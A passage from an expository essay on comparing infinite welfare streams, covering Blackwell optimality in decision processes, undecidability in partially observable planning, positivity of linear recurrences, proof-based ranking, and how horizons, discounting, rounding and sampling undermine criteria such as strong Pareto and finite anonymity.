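| Long-run average | none | tie | tie |
| Overtaking | lead is positive throughout the cycle | unranked | unranked |
| Lauwers's overtaking | lead is never negative and sometimes positive | A | unranked |
| Patient limit, with a margin | average lead over a cycle is positive | A | tie |
| Patient limit, no margin | discounted lead is positive for every δ near 1 | A | 1, −2, 1, … |

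The discounted difference between A and B is 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 + δ). This is more than ½ for every δ below 1 and approaches ½ as δ approaches 1, so A wins under the patient limit even with a margin. A finite advantage like this disappears in the long-run average. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* describes how closely the long-run average resembles the limit of the discounted sum when the sum is scaled so that a constant stream of 1s is worth 1. On that scale, A's advantage is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

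For the repeating block 1, −2, 1, the discounted sum is (1 − δ)²/(1 − δ³). It is positive for every δ below 1 but approaches zero as δ approaches 1, so the result depends on whether the criterion requires the sum to stay above some fixed positive number. A program can decide every comparison of this kind, because the discounted sum of a repeating stream is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and simple algebra gives its sign when δ is just below 1.

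Ranking by g and then h is complete on this class. It satisfies strong Pareto, because a gain at one position raises h and a gain in every cycle raises g. It also satisfies finite anonymity, for the same reason overtaking does. The theorems of Zame and Lauwers don't apply, because they rely on streams that never settle into a repeating pattern.

### Finite decision processes

A Markov decision process is a finite environment like those in the results on learning, with a reward for each action. Suppose the agent already knows all the rewards and transition probabilities and can always see which state it is in. A stationary policy picks an action based only on the current state. Jonsson (2017) notes in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* that the expected rewards under any stationary policy form a repeating stream plus a stream with a finite sum. The policy's average reward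 g and its bias h are therefore still well defined, and a program can find them by solving linear equations.

Average reward and bias are the first two terms in a formula for discounted value. If the interest rate is ρ, so that δ = 1/(1 + ρ), and the first reward is discounted by one step like the others, then for small ρ the value of a policy is

g/ρ + h + terms that vanish as ρ goes to zero

Comparing two patient policies therefore means comparing g first and h second, much as a program compares hyperreal values by their coefficients.

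Jonsson gives an example with a single choice. One action leads to the rewards U = 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the other to V = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which is c followed by U. U's cumulative lead over V alternates between 2 − c and −c, and the discounted difference between the streams is 2/(1 + δ) − c. When c is 0, U and V are A and B with every number doubled.

| c | Average reward | Overtaking | Bias | Discounted sum |
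|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie | unranked | U, by 1 | U for every δ |
| 1 | tie | unranked | tie | U for every δ |
| 1.2 | tie | unranked | V, by 0.2 | U if δ is below ⅔, V if above |
| 3 | tie | V | V, by 2 | V for every δ |

Overtaking often leaves the agent with no best policy. Bias gives a result for every c. V is U delayed by one period, with c received to make up for the delay, and the two tie at c = 1 because that is exactly enough. Jonsson and Voorneveld had earlier proposed that fair compensation for such a delay is the stream's average, which is 1 for U.

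Jonsson also shows that little choice of ranking remains on this class. Suppose a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and counts a stream as equally good after two of its positions are swapped. Suppose also that putting the same first period in front of two streams, or adding the same stream to both, never changes their order, and that x is at least as good as y if x beats y whenever both are cut off late enough. If the ranking is also complete on streams from stationary policies, and continuous in roughly Svensson's sense, it must rank those streams by average reward and then by bias. This is a strong result for anyone who adds up welfare, but an egalitarian can reject the condition about adding the same stream to both, because it makes a gain count equally whether the person who gets it is well off or badly off.

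### The discount factor beyond which nothing changes

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor close enough to 1. This definition applies the patient limit without a margin to policies. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite decision process has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy.

The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Two different functions of this kind cross only finitely many times, and there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a last crossing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The last segment begins at the Blackwell discount factor, which is ⅔ in Jonsson's example with c = 1.2.

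An agent that knows this factor can plan for an undiscounted future by solving a single discounted problem. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) points out that an upper bound on the factor is enough. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that the optimal policy stops changing once the interest rate is below

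1/(4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × K)

Here n is the number of states, the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, every probability is a multiple of 1/M, and K is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. In Jonsson's example, multiplying the rewards by 5 makes them whole numbers, with W = 10, n = 3, M = 1 and K = 6. The formula gives an interest rate of 1/240, or a discount factor of about 0.996. This rate is safe but far below the true threshold of ½.

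Other problems require a rate almost as low as the formula gives. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can do nothing forever and get 0, or attempt a project and get a reward of −1 for each attempt. With ten states and M = 10, the project succeeds only if nine steps in a row succeed, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so its long-run average reward is 1. But success takes about a billion attempts on average, so trying is better than doing nothing only if the interest rate is below about one in a billion. The formula gives a rate of about one in 1.8 trillion.

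A single agent can still handle a discount factor this close to 1, because the factor has only a dozen or so digits and linear programming can solve a discounted problem in time polynomial in the number of digits. No polynomial-time method is known for finding Blackwell optimal policies in two-player games, which Allamigeon and colleagues also cover. The bound requires the probabilities to be exact fractions with a known denominator, so it does not cover errors in estimated parameters.

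A single discount factor can serve any finite collection of problems, because the highest of their thresholds works for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact to train AI models to reason. An infinite collection may have no such factor. If the project above can require any number of successful steps, the thresholds come arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent with a fixed discount factor will turn down some projects that a patient agent would pursue.

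### Hidden states

All this assumes that the agent can see the current state. If it gets only partial or noisy signals, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent has to plan using a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

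Their proof adapts an earlier result about agents that observe nothing. A plan for such an agent is just a list of actions, yet no program can always tell whether a good enough list exists. Even with finitely many states, the agent can have infinitely many possible beliefs. The exact probabilities in a belief can store an unlimited amount of information, so updating them can imitate the steps of any computation.

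Discounting again makes the problem easier, because ignoring distant steps changes the value only slightly and a program can solve the shortened problem exactly. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this argument to show that a program can approximate the best discounted value to any precision, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. It is still undecidable whether that value exceeds a given threshold, but a program can confirm every case in which it does.

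In general, no algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) also attributes this result to Madani and colleagues, and cites a more recent proof that plans with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best value. A machine can list all such plans, compute the average reward of each, and switch whenever it finds one better than its current plan by more than ε/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it switches at most 2/ε times and ends up with an ε-optimal plan, but it can't determine when it has found that plan. Finding a good plan is therefore limit computable here, unlike in the left-or-right environment, where no limit-computable policy came close to the best average.

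Asadi and colleagues identify a class of problems for which approximation succeeds. A problem is "revealing" if, at every step, the agent has some chance of learning the exact state, as with a sensor that reports either the true value or nothing. Each full report removes the accumulated uncertainty. Their algorithm first tracks only which states are possible, not their probabilities, and finds the sets of possibilities in which the agent can remain forever. The best long-run average within such a set doesn't depend on the initial belief, so the algorithm can replace an endless future with a single bet of the same value, leaving an easier problem of reaching a target.

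The algorithm takes exponential time, and Asadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, no matter what fixed error below ½ the agent tolerates. A comparison can therefore be computable but still impractical for problems with many states.

### Streams from linear recurrences

In a linear recurrence of order d, each term is a weighted sum of the previous d terms, with fixed weights. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …, for example, each term is the sum of the previous two. Such streams appear in models where the same linear rule governs growth in every period. The expected rewards of a stationary policy also follow a linear recurrence, at least after the first few steps.

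If two worlds follow linear recurrences, so does the lead of one over the other, and its order is at most one more than the sum of their orders. One world overtakes the other exactly when its lead is negative only finitely often and zero only finitely often. A program can check the zero condition for every order. The other condition is called ultimate positivity, and Ouaknine and Worrell (2013) proved in *Positivity Problems for Low-Order Linear Recurrence Sequences* that it is decidable in polynomial time up to order 5. A program can therefore apply overtaking to any two worlds that follow recurrences of order 2 or lower.

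An example from Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, shows what the algorithm has to do. Suppose the lead at position n is

5ⁿ × (c + 50 cos nθ) − 24 × 3ⁿ

where θ is the angle whose cosine is 4/5. The angle nθ never repeats exactly, so the cosine comes arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1. If c is below 50, the bracket is clearly negative infinitely often, and the lead is too. If c is above 50, the bracket stays above a fixed positive number, and 5ⁿ eventually outweighs 3ⁿ.

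The difficult case is c = 50, where the bracket is never negative but comes arbitrarily close to zero. Baker's theorem, a result in number theory, shows that the bracket can't shrink faster than some negative power of n. The ratio of 3ⁿ to 5ⁿ shrinks exponentially, which is faster, so the lead is positive from some date on, and the theorem can be used to calculate such a date.

Order 6 is a barrier for a different reason. Consider the lead

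n × (1 − cos nθ) − r sin nθ

where the cosine and sine of θ are fractions and r is a positive fraction. This lead is usually large, but it falls close to zero whenever nθ is close to a whole number of turns. With cos θ = 3/5, sin θ = 4/5 and r = 1, it is negative at positions 1, 7 and 61 and positive at all the others up to 61. Whether it keeps falling below zero depends on how closely fractions can approximate θ/2π. Ouaknine and Worrell showed that a program able to decide ultimate positivity at order 6 could compute a constant measuring this for every such angle. Bacik and colleagues consider even approximating these constants out of reach at present.

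The difficulty remains even when welfare is bounded, because dividing the lead at each position n by 2ⁿ keeps its sign and makes the welfare differences shrink to zero. Using the patient limit instead of overtaking avoids the problem. If the discounted sums converge for every δ below 1, the discounted lead of a linear recurrence of any order is a ratio of two polynomials, and a program can find its sign near δ = 1 with the same algebra as for repeating streams. In the order 6 example, the lead's average grows without limit, so the patient limit ranks the leading world higher.

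Overtaking is easier to decide if the lead is "simple", meaning that the polynomial describing its recurrence has no repeated roots. Ouaknine and Worrell later proved that ultimate positivity is decidable for simple recurrences of every order. The table summarises what Bacik and colleagues report for this and three related questions.

| Question about the lead of x over y | Meaning | Decidable for |
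|---|---|---|
| Ultimate positivity | x is never behind from some date on | order 5 or lower, and all simple recurrences |
| Infinitely many zeros | the totals draw level infinitely often | all orders |
| Positivity | x is never behind at any date | order 5 or lower, and simple recurrences of order 9 or lower |
| Skolem problem | the totals draw level at some date | order 4 or lower |

Research in 2026 has not extended the results on ultimate positivity. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026), from November, still cites the result for simple recurrences. Researchers have been more active on the Skolem problem, which Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell showed is decidable if a conjecture about prime gaps holds. But *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) lists order 5 as unsettled, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic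 Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) describes the general problem as still open in November.

For simple recurrences of high order, a program may be able to prove that x overtakes y but not find when. Bacik and colleagues give an example of order 10 whose terms have the form w² − 2ⁿ, where w is a sum of four oscillating terms that grow at the same rate. A theorem guarantees that w² exceeds 2ⁿ for all large enough n, but its known proofs don't show how large n must be. None of the first million terms is negative, and nobody knows whether a later one is. A permanent lead counts as overtaking even if it starts at an unknown and possibly enormous date, but it may matter little to an agent that expects to revise its plans.

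### Comparison by proof

A machine can also compare worlds outside these classes by searching for a proof. Given two programs, it goes through all possible proofs in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory. If it finds a proof that one world overtakes the other, it outputs that ranking and stops. The ranking is never wrong if the system proves only true statements. The machine can use any argument the system can express, including those behind all the algorithms above.

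Some true rankings have no proof. Suppose the programs F and G, which defeat any guessing machine, run the ranking machine on their own source code. Any ranking it gave would be wrong, so a machine that is never wrong never gives one. F then produces 1s forever and G produces 0s forever. F's world is better at every position, but the machine will never find a proof of this.

We can see that F's world is better because we assumed that the formal system proves only true statements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove even its own consistency. A machine that also had our assumption as an axiom could rank this pair, but the same construction would produce another pair that it couldn't rank.

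A time limit on the search doesn't solve the problem either. If a program could calculate a sufficient limit from the lengths of the two descriptions, it could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To decide whether a program P stops, it would compare the zero world with a world that has a 1 where P stops and 0s everywhere else. If no proof appeared within the limit, it would conclude that P never stops.

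The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a less artificial example. Let Hₙ be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n, the sum of the divisors of n is at most Hₙ + e^Hₙ × ln Hₙ. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32.

Suppose a world has welfare 1 at every position until a search through the numbers 1, 2, 3, … finds one that exceeds its limit, and −1 from then on. If the hypothesis is true, the search never finds such a number, and this world overtakes the zero world. If it is false, the zero world eventually overtakes this one, because this world's running total falls forever once the number is found. The search would in principle have disproved a false hypothesis by finding a counterexample, but confirming a true one required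 a proof, which nobody had for 167 years.

That changed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it passed several independent checks. A ranking machine can now add a few lines to this proof to show that the world above is better than the zero world.

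An attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof. The machine only has to check the proof, not understand it. Finding it is harder, because a machine that tried every possible text in order of length would never reach 17 million lines in practice. The number of worlds a machine can rank by proof therefore depends heavily on its mathematical ability.

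## What numerical approximation does to the guarantees

A machine with no proof and no special class of worlds to rely on can still calculate an approximate answer. This often works poorly for infinite worlds, unlike in engineering, where a small error in the calculation usually causes a small error in the result. Even a numerically accurate approximation can lose the properties that made a criterion attractive, such as strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

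### Cutting off at a horizon

The simplest approximation adds up welfare up to some position H, the horizon, and ignores everything after it. This gives a complete ranking that is easy to compute. It satisfies weak Pareto, because a stream that is better at every position has the higher total over the first H positions.

Summing only the first H positions violates strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Suppose H is 1,000. A world with a single 1 at position 1,001 and zeros elsewhere has a total of 0, so it ties with a world of all zeros, although it is better at one position and worse at none. Swapping positions 1 and 1,001 raises its total to 1, but finite anonymity requires the swap to make no difference. A longer horizon only moves these failures to later positions. By the rearrangement argument, any machine that reads finitely many terms and satisfies weak Pareto must violate finite anonymity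 somewhere.

This matters more because even a long horizon doesn't always put the better world first. Suppose x has value 1 at positions 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on, and y has value 1 in the gaps. The world with the higher total then keeps switching as the horizon grows.

| Horizon | Total of x | Total of y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | x by 9 |
| 99 | 9 | 90 | y by 81 |
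| 999 | 909 | 90 | x by 819 |
| 9,999 | 909 | 9,090 | y by 8,181 |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 9,090 | x by 81,819 |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon reverses the ranking and makes the winning margin about ten times larger, so no horizon gives a reliable ranking. The overtaking criterion and the long-run average both leave the two worlds unranked, but a machine that stops at a finite horizon still outputs a clear winner.

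A common test for this kind of error is to double the horizon and see whether the answer changes. Here x leads at horizons of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 but trails by 1,382 at 3,200. With longer blocks, the ranking of a pair like this can stay the same through any fixed number of doublings before it reverses.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a stream similar to x: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Its running average swings between ⅓ and ⅔ forever, while that of x swings between about 1/11 and 10/11.

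Under one of Jonsson's conditions for finite decision processes, a ranking holds if every late enough cut-off supports it. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) uses a similar continuity axiom that replaces everything after the cut-off with zeros. The axiom doesn't apply to x and y, because the ranking of the shortened streams never stops changing. A machine also can't use the axiom by testing only finitely many horizons.

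Filling the missing part with zeros doesn't work for the long-run average, because every shortened stream is then worth 0 and they all tie. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* therefore fills in the missing part either by continuing at the average of the first T terms or by repeating those terms forever. In both cases, the stream's long-run average equals the average of its first T terms. For x, that is 0.91 when T is 999 and 0.09 when T is 9,999, so the reversals remain.

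An agent that acts repeatedly also needs either a fixed horizon or one that moves ahead with it. Game-playing programs often look a set number of moves ahead, and Hutter points out that this can make an agent keep changing its plan. For example, the agent described earlier waits forever because it always prefers acting at the next step to acting now. With a horizon fixed at step 100, it would act at step 100.

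### Discounting with a factor near 1

Discounting replaces the sudden cut-off with weights that shrink gradually. As before, if welfare lies between 0 and 1 and a constant stream of 1s is worth 1, everything after position H is worth at most δᴴ. To keep this within ε, take logarithms of δᴴ ≤ ε, which gives

H ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/δ)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same formula for what it calls the effective horizon. With ε = 0.01, the machine needs 459 steps for δ = 0.99 and about 46,050 for δ = 0.9999. Greater precision requires far fewer additional steps. With δ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 229.

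If a program leaves the discounted sum unscaled, the tail after H steps can be as large as r × δᴴ/(1 − δ), where r is the largest possible reward. With r = 1 and δ = 0.99, keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes 917 steps, instead of 459 with the sum scaled by 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues use the same tail bound to show that a program can compute certain discounted objectives.

The error in the discounted value has a known bound. The exact discounted value satisfies strong Pareto, but a calculation that stops at H omits improvements after H. The truncated values establish which world is better only if they differ by more than ε. Treating smaller differences as ties makes the relation intransitive, so it is not a complete ranking in the usual sense. If three worlds are worth 0.500, 0.508 and 0.516 and ε is 0.01, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats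 the first. Comparing the truncated values directly restores transitivity, but may put close pairs in the wrong order.

Discounting violates finite anonymity by an amount that depends on how far welfare moves. With δ = 0.9999, moving a unit of welfare from position 1 to position 2 reduces its weight by 0.01 percent, and moving it to position 10,001 reduces it by 63 percent. A designer could choose δ so that weights differ by no more than 1 percent over the first million positions, but positions far beyond that would still count for almost nothing. With that δ, the formula requires about 458 million steps for an error of 0.01.

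It may seem that these biases disappear as δ approaches 1, leaving an impartial ranking. For x and y they don't. A block of 1s from position a to position b is worth δᵃ⁻¹ − δᵇ, so the value of x is

1 − δ⁹ + δ⁹⁹ − δ⁹⁹⁹ + δ⁹⁹⁹⁹ − …

and the value of y is 1 minus this.

| δ | Steps needed for ε = 0.01 | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
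| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each extra 9 in δ reverses the ranking of x and y, and some values in between give larger margins. At δ = 0.9975, x is worth 0.72 and y 0.28, and at δ = 0.99975 these values are swapped. The machine can calculate every number in the table to any precision, but none of them approximates an impartial value of x, because the discounted value has no limit as δ approaches 1. A finite decision process has a Blackwell discount factor, above which the same policy stays optimal, but this pair has no such threshold.

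*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) sets out the relevant theorems for bounded streams. As δ approaches 1, the range over which the discounted value keeps moving lies within the corresponding range for the running average. For x, these ranges are about 0.28 to 0.72 and 0.09 to 0.91. If the discounted value converges, the running average must converge to the same number, so moving δ closer to 1 can't make the discounted value converge when the running average doesn't.

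In one of their examples, a stream alternates blocks of 0s and 1s whose lengths are the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. As δ approaches 1, the discounted value repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1, which is the largest oscillation possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such streams can arise in very simple environments. Bishop and colleagues describe a process with one state and two actions, which have costs of 1 and 0. An agent that chooses actions by a timetable can produce any stream of 0s and 1s, including x. In finite processes, policies that depend only on the current state don't have this problem, and the best achievable discounted value always approaches the best achievable average. Discounting can therefore estimate how well an agent could do in a known finite environment, even though it can't give every policy a stable value.

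One can still define an explicit value for x. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* considers several rules, including one that values a stream at the lower limit of its discounted value as δ approaches 1. This rule satisfies finite anonymity and uniform Pareto, which requires a stream to rank higher if it is better at every position by at least some fixed amount. It gives x and y about 0.28 each, so they tie. However, adding x and y position by position gives a constant stream of 1s, which the rule values at 1 rather than about 0.56. The rule also doesn't help a machine that can only test particular values of δ, because the discounted value may always be lower at some untested δ closer to 1.

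A fixed δ can cause the opposite problem, where the average converges but the agent's valuation doesn't. Hutter's example is the stream 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …, in which each block is one term longer than the last. Its long-run average is ½. But at the start of a very long block, an agent that discounts at a fixed rate gives almost no weight to rewards beyond that block, so it values its future at nearly 1 if the block is all 1s and nearly 0 if it is all 0s.

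Hutter's remedy gives position k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). At step k, half of the remaining weight falls in the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as k grows, without revising its earlier plans. With these weights, the value of the remaining future converges if and only if the running average does. This value doesn't converge for x, whose remaining future is worth 10/11 at step 100 and 1/11 at step 1,000.

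If the weights fall even more slowly, in proportion to 1/(k ln² k), the future value of Hutter's doubling stream converges to ½, although the stream has no long-run average. A calculation can therefore converge when the quantity the designer wanted does not exist.

### Rounding infinite values

A program could avoid horizons by storing hyperreal values such as 0.7ω + 12 as pairs of coefficients. Coefficients that come from measurements or forecasts will contain errors. An error of 0.001 in the coefficient of ω changes the value by 0.001ω, which is larger than any finite number, while the same error in the finite term changes it by only 0.001.

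The worlds 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … have the exact values ω and ω − 1, so the first is better by one unit. Suppose a program estimates their first coefficients separately and gets 0.9996 and 1.0003, when both are exactly 1. Each estimate is accurate to within 0.001, but the program concludes that the second world is infinitely better. Two worlds that differ by a single swap can be misranked in the same way, so separate estimates can violate finite anonymity as well as strong Pareto. Rounding both estimates to 1.00 produces a tie here, but two nearly equal estimates can also fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

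Rounded probabilities can cause an infinite error too. In Bostrom's example, the first act is worth ω + 2 and the second is worth ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. At p = ⅓ the acts are equally good. If a program cuts the probabilities ⅓ and ⅔ to 0.333 and 0.666, the second act's expected value becomes 0.999ω + 1.998. The missing thousandth of probability makes the second act look infinitely worse than the first. Exact fractions prevent this mistake, but not errors in estimating the probabilities. If one possible world is worth ω and the other is worth nothing, misjudging the first world's probability by 0.001 changes the expected value by 0.001ω.

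Ord points out that every finite hyperreal has a unique nearest real number, so a program can round to it if infinitesimal differences don't matter. An infinite value has no nearest real number, but a program can divide it by ω and then round. If the stream has a long-run average, the result is that average. For 0, 1, 1, …, dividing gives 1 − 1/ω, which rounds to 1, so the stream can no longer be distinguished from 1, 1, 1, …. Ord compares taking an ordinary average to putting a dark filter over a camera lens, which makes a very bright scene visible but hides the detail in its shadows.

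If the rounding is exact, the ranking still satisfies finite anonymity but violates strong Pareto, because rounding removes every finite difference. Streams are then ranked by their long-run average. For streams without an average, the rounded result depends on the ultrafilter. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* proves that an additive valuation with certain other natural properties must lie between the lower and upper limits of the running average. For x, this allows any value from 1/11 to 10/11. The proof that such valuations exist for all bounded streams uses the axiom of choice, and the paper leaves open whether the axiom is necessary.

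A better method is to subtract before estimating. Suppose two worlds are each worth roughly 0.7ω, and a program is given the fact that they are identical after day 1,000. It can estimate the difference between them on each of the first 1,000 days to within 0.001 and add the results. The total error is then at most one unit, and the program gets there without estimating the coefficient of ω. Subtracting two separately estimated totals would leave an infinite error. For Bostrom's two acts, removing the common ω from every outcome leaves a comparison between 2 and 3(1 − p), so an error of 0.001 in p changes the result by 0.003.

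Comparing differences makes sense only for criteria that depend on nothing else. These include overtaking and the other criteria that Jonsson and Voorneveld examine, but not egalitarian criteria. The comparison also requires a guarantee that the later differences are exactly zero or shrink fast enough to have a bounded sum. If the program's forecast is wrong by 0.001 every day forever, the error is again 0.001ω.

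An estimated average can sometimes give the finite difference in value between two worlds accurately, as Jonsson and Voorneveld's rule for compensating a delay shows. Under their criterion, which takes the limit of discounted differences, delaying a stream by one period without compensation makes it worse by exactly its long-run average. A program that estimates the average to within 0.001 can therefore estimate this loss to within 0.001, even though it can't estimate either world's total to within any finite margin.

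### Sampling average welfare

Sampling aims only at the average level of welfare. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1 and a machine draws n positions independently, with every position in the population equally likely. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that the sample average differs from the true average by at least t is no more than

2 × e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to 0.05 with t = 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, so about 18,450 draws are enough for an error of ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence. The number doesn't depend on the size of the population, which makes sampling look ideal for very large worlds.

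The guarantee doesn't extend to an infinite world, because nobody can draw from infinitely many positions with equal probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to infinity if each were the same positive number and to zero if each were zero. The machine has to sample from the first N positions instead. With 18,450 draws from x, the estimate will probably be within 0.01 of 0.91 if N is 999, and within 0.01 of 0.09 if N is 9,999. Both estimates are accurate for the first N positions, but x has no long-run average for them to approximate.

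Ranking worlds by sampling can't satisfy strong Pareto, even if the sample is perfect. If one person among a billion becomes better off, a sample of 18,450 has about a 1 in 54,000 chance of including that person. Finite anonymity holds in a limited sense, because rearranging welfare among the first N positions doesn't change the chance of any result. It fails if welfare moves into or out of those positions.

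Sampling the same positions in both worlds prevents a more serious mistake, which is ranking a world below another that is no better at any position. Separate samples can cause this by chance, even when the first world is slightly better everywhere. If the positions are the same and the first world is nowhere worse, every sampled difference is zero or positive, so the estimate can't rank it below the second.

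An agent confined to one region has a further problem. Hutter notes that no finite initial part of a stream affects its long-run average. Whatever the agent finds in its own region is therefore logically compatible with any average from 0 to 1 for the whole world. Suppose half of all regions average 0.9 and the other half average 0.1, so the world's average is 0.5. An agent in one of the better regions can take 18,450 samples and still report 0.9 ± 0.01, because all its samples come from a single region.

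To extend the result beyond its region, the agent must assume that welfare is distributed in much the same way everywhere. For example, it might assume that average welfare in every region of a certain size is within 0.01 of the world average. An estimate within 0.01 of the local average would then be within 0.02 of the world average. The agent can't establish this assumption from its data, which come from a single region. Cosmologists often assume that matter is spread evenly on very large scales, but this doesn't guarantee that welfare is too.

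The average also depends on the order in which the agent lists the population. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of ½. If we list the same people with two at welfare 1 before each one at welfare 0, the average becomes ⅔. Asheim and colleagues point out that averages over time violate the requirement that a ranking stay the same when both worlds are reordered in the same way. A sampling plan for an infinite population therefore has no well-defined target until the agent chooses an order.

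### Knowing when to stop

Some approximations have a known error bound, such as a discounted sum with a fixed δ, so a machine can calculate in advance how long to run for a given accuracy. Others converge, but the machine can't compute when their error will fall below a given margin and stay there. The limit-computable values that an ε-optimal version of AIXI uses are an example. Still others, like the running average of x, never converge.

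The same calculation can belong to any of these groups, depending on what information the machine has about the stream. For welfare between 0 and 1, the running average of the first n terms gives the following guarantees.

| What the machine knows | What the running average guarantees |
|---|---|
| The stream repeats a block of at most 1,000 terms from the start | The error is at most 1,000/n, so 100,000 terms are enough for 0.01 |
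| The stream has a long-run average | The error goes to zero, but no number of terms is known to be enough |
| Welfare is between 0 and 1 | Nothing, because the average may never settle |

In the second case, a steady reading is not by itself evidence of accuracy, because a very long run of 1s can be followed by 0s forever.

Even with a program for the stream, the machine can't generally determine which case it is in. Given an endless series of programs Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, …, each of which lists numbers, one can write a stream whose running average rises to about 1/2ᵏ whenever Qₖ lists a new number and returns to nearly zero in between. This requires making each block of constant welfare long enough. The running average settles exactly when every program in the series lists only finitely many numbers. Whether it settles is therefore a question with three alternating quantifiers, one more than overtaking,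 and even a double halting oracle can't answer it in every case.

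## Choosing between worlds that cannot be ranked

Any explicit ranking over the set of all utility streams must leave some pairs unranked if it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so the agent needs another rule for choosing between those pairs. Overtaking, for example, leaves almost every pair unranked if both worlds are drawn at random from the same distribution.

### Explicit rankings with gaps

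Lauwers describes two ways to build an explicit partial ranking of infinite streams from rankings of finite lists. The first looks for a position T after which one stream is at least as good as the other at every position. If its first T terms are also at least as good, under whichever finite ranking the designer has chosen, the whole stream is at least as good. Lauwers compares these streams:

K = 0.3 for 3,001 periods, then 0.5 forever

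L = 0.2 for 2,000 periods, then 0.5 forever

M = 0.1 for 1,000 periods, 0.3 for the next 1,000, then 0.5 forever

They are identical after period 3,001, so the result depends only on the finite ranking.

| Finite ranking | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | total welfare | L and M tie, both above K |
| Leximin | the worst-off period, then the second worst, and so on | K, then L, then M |
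| Generalised Lorenz | the total of the k worst-off periods, for every k | L above M, K unranked against both |
| Suppes–Sen | both lists sorted from worst to best, place by place | no pair ranked |

Lauwers's second method applies the finite ranking at every horizon. It counts one stream as at least as good as another if the first ranks at least as high at all but finitely many horizons. With total welfare as the finite ranking, this is a version of overtaking. It ranks 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, … above 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …, because the first stream's total is higher at every horizon. The first method can't rank this pair, since each stream is better at infinitely many positions.

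The designer can fill more gaps by counting one world as at least as good as another when its total is at least as high at every large enough horizon that is a multiple of some whole number k. A = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 1, … then tie, because their totals are equal at every even horizon. The ranking is still explicit. For streams of fractions, whether one is at least as good as the other is still a Σ₂ question, so the extra rankings don't move the problem to a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

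They do create a problem for an agent that restarts its calculation each day. The streams 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … tie. Both start with a 0, so after the first day the agent compares 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The second ties with 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is worse than the first by strong Pareto. The agent therefore strictly prefers the first stream today, although it was indifferent yesterday and has learned nothing since.

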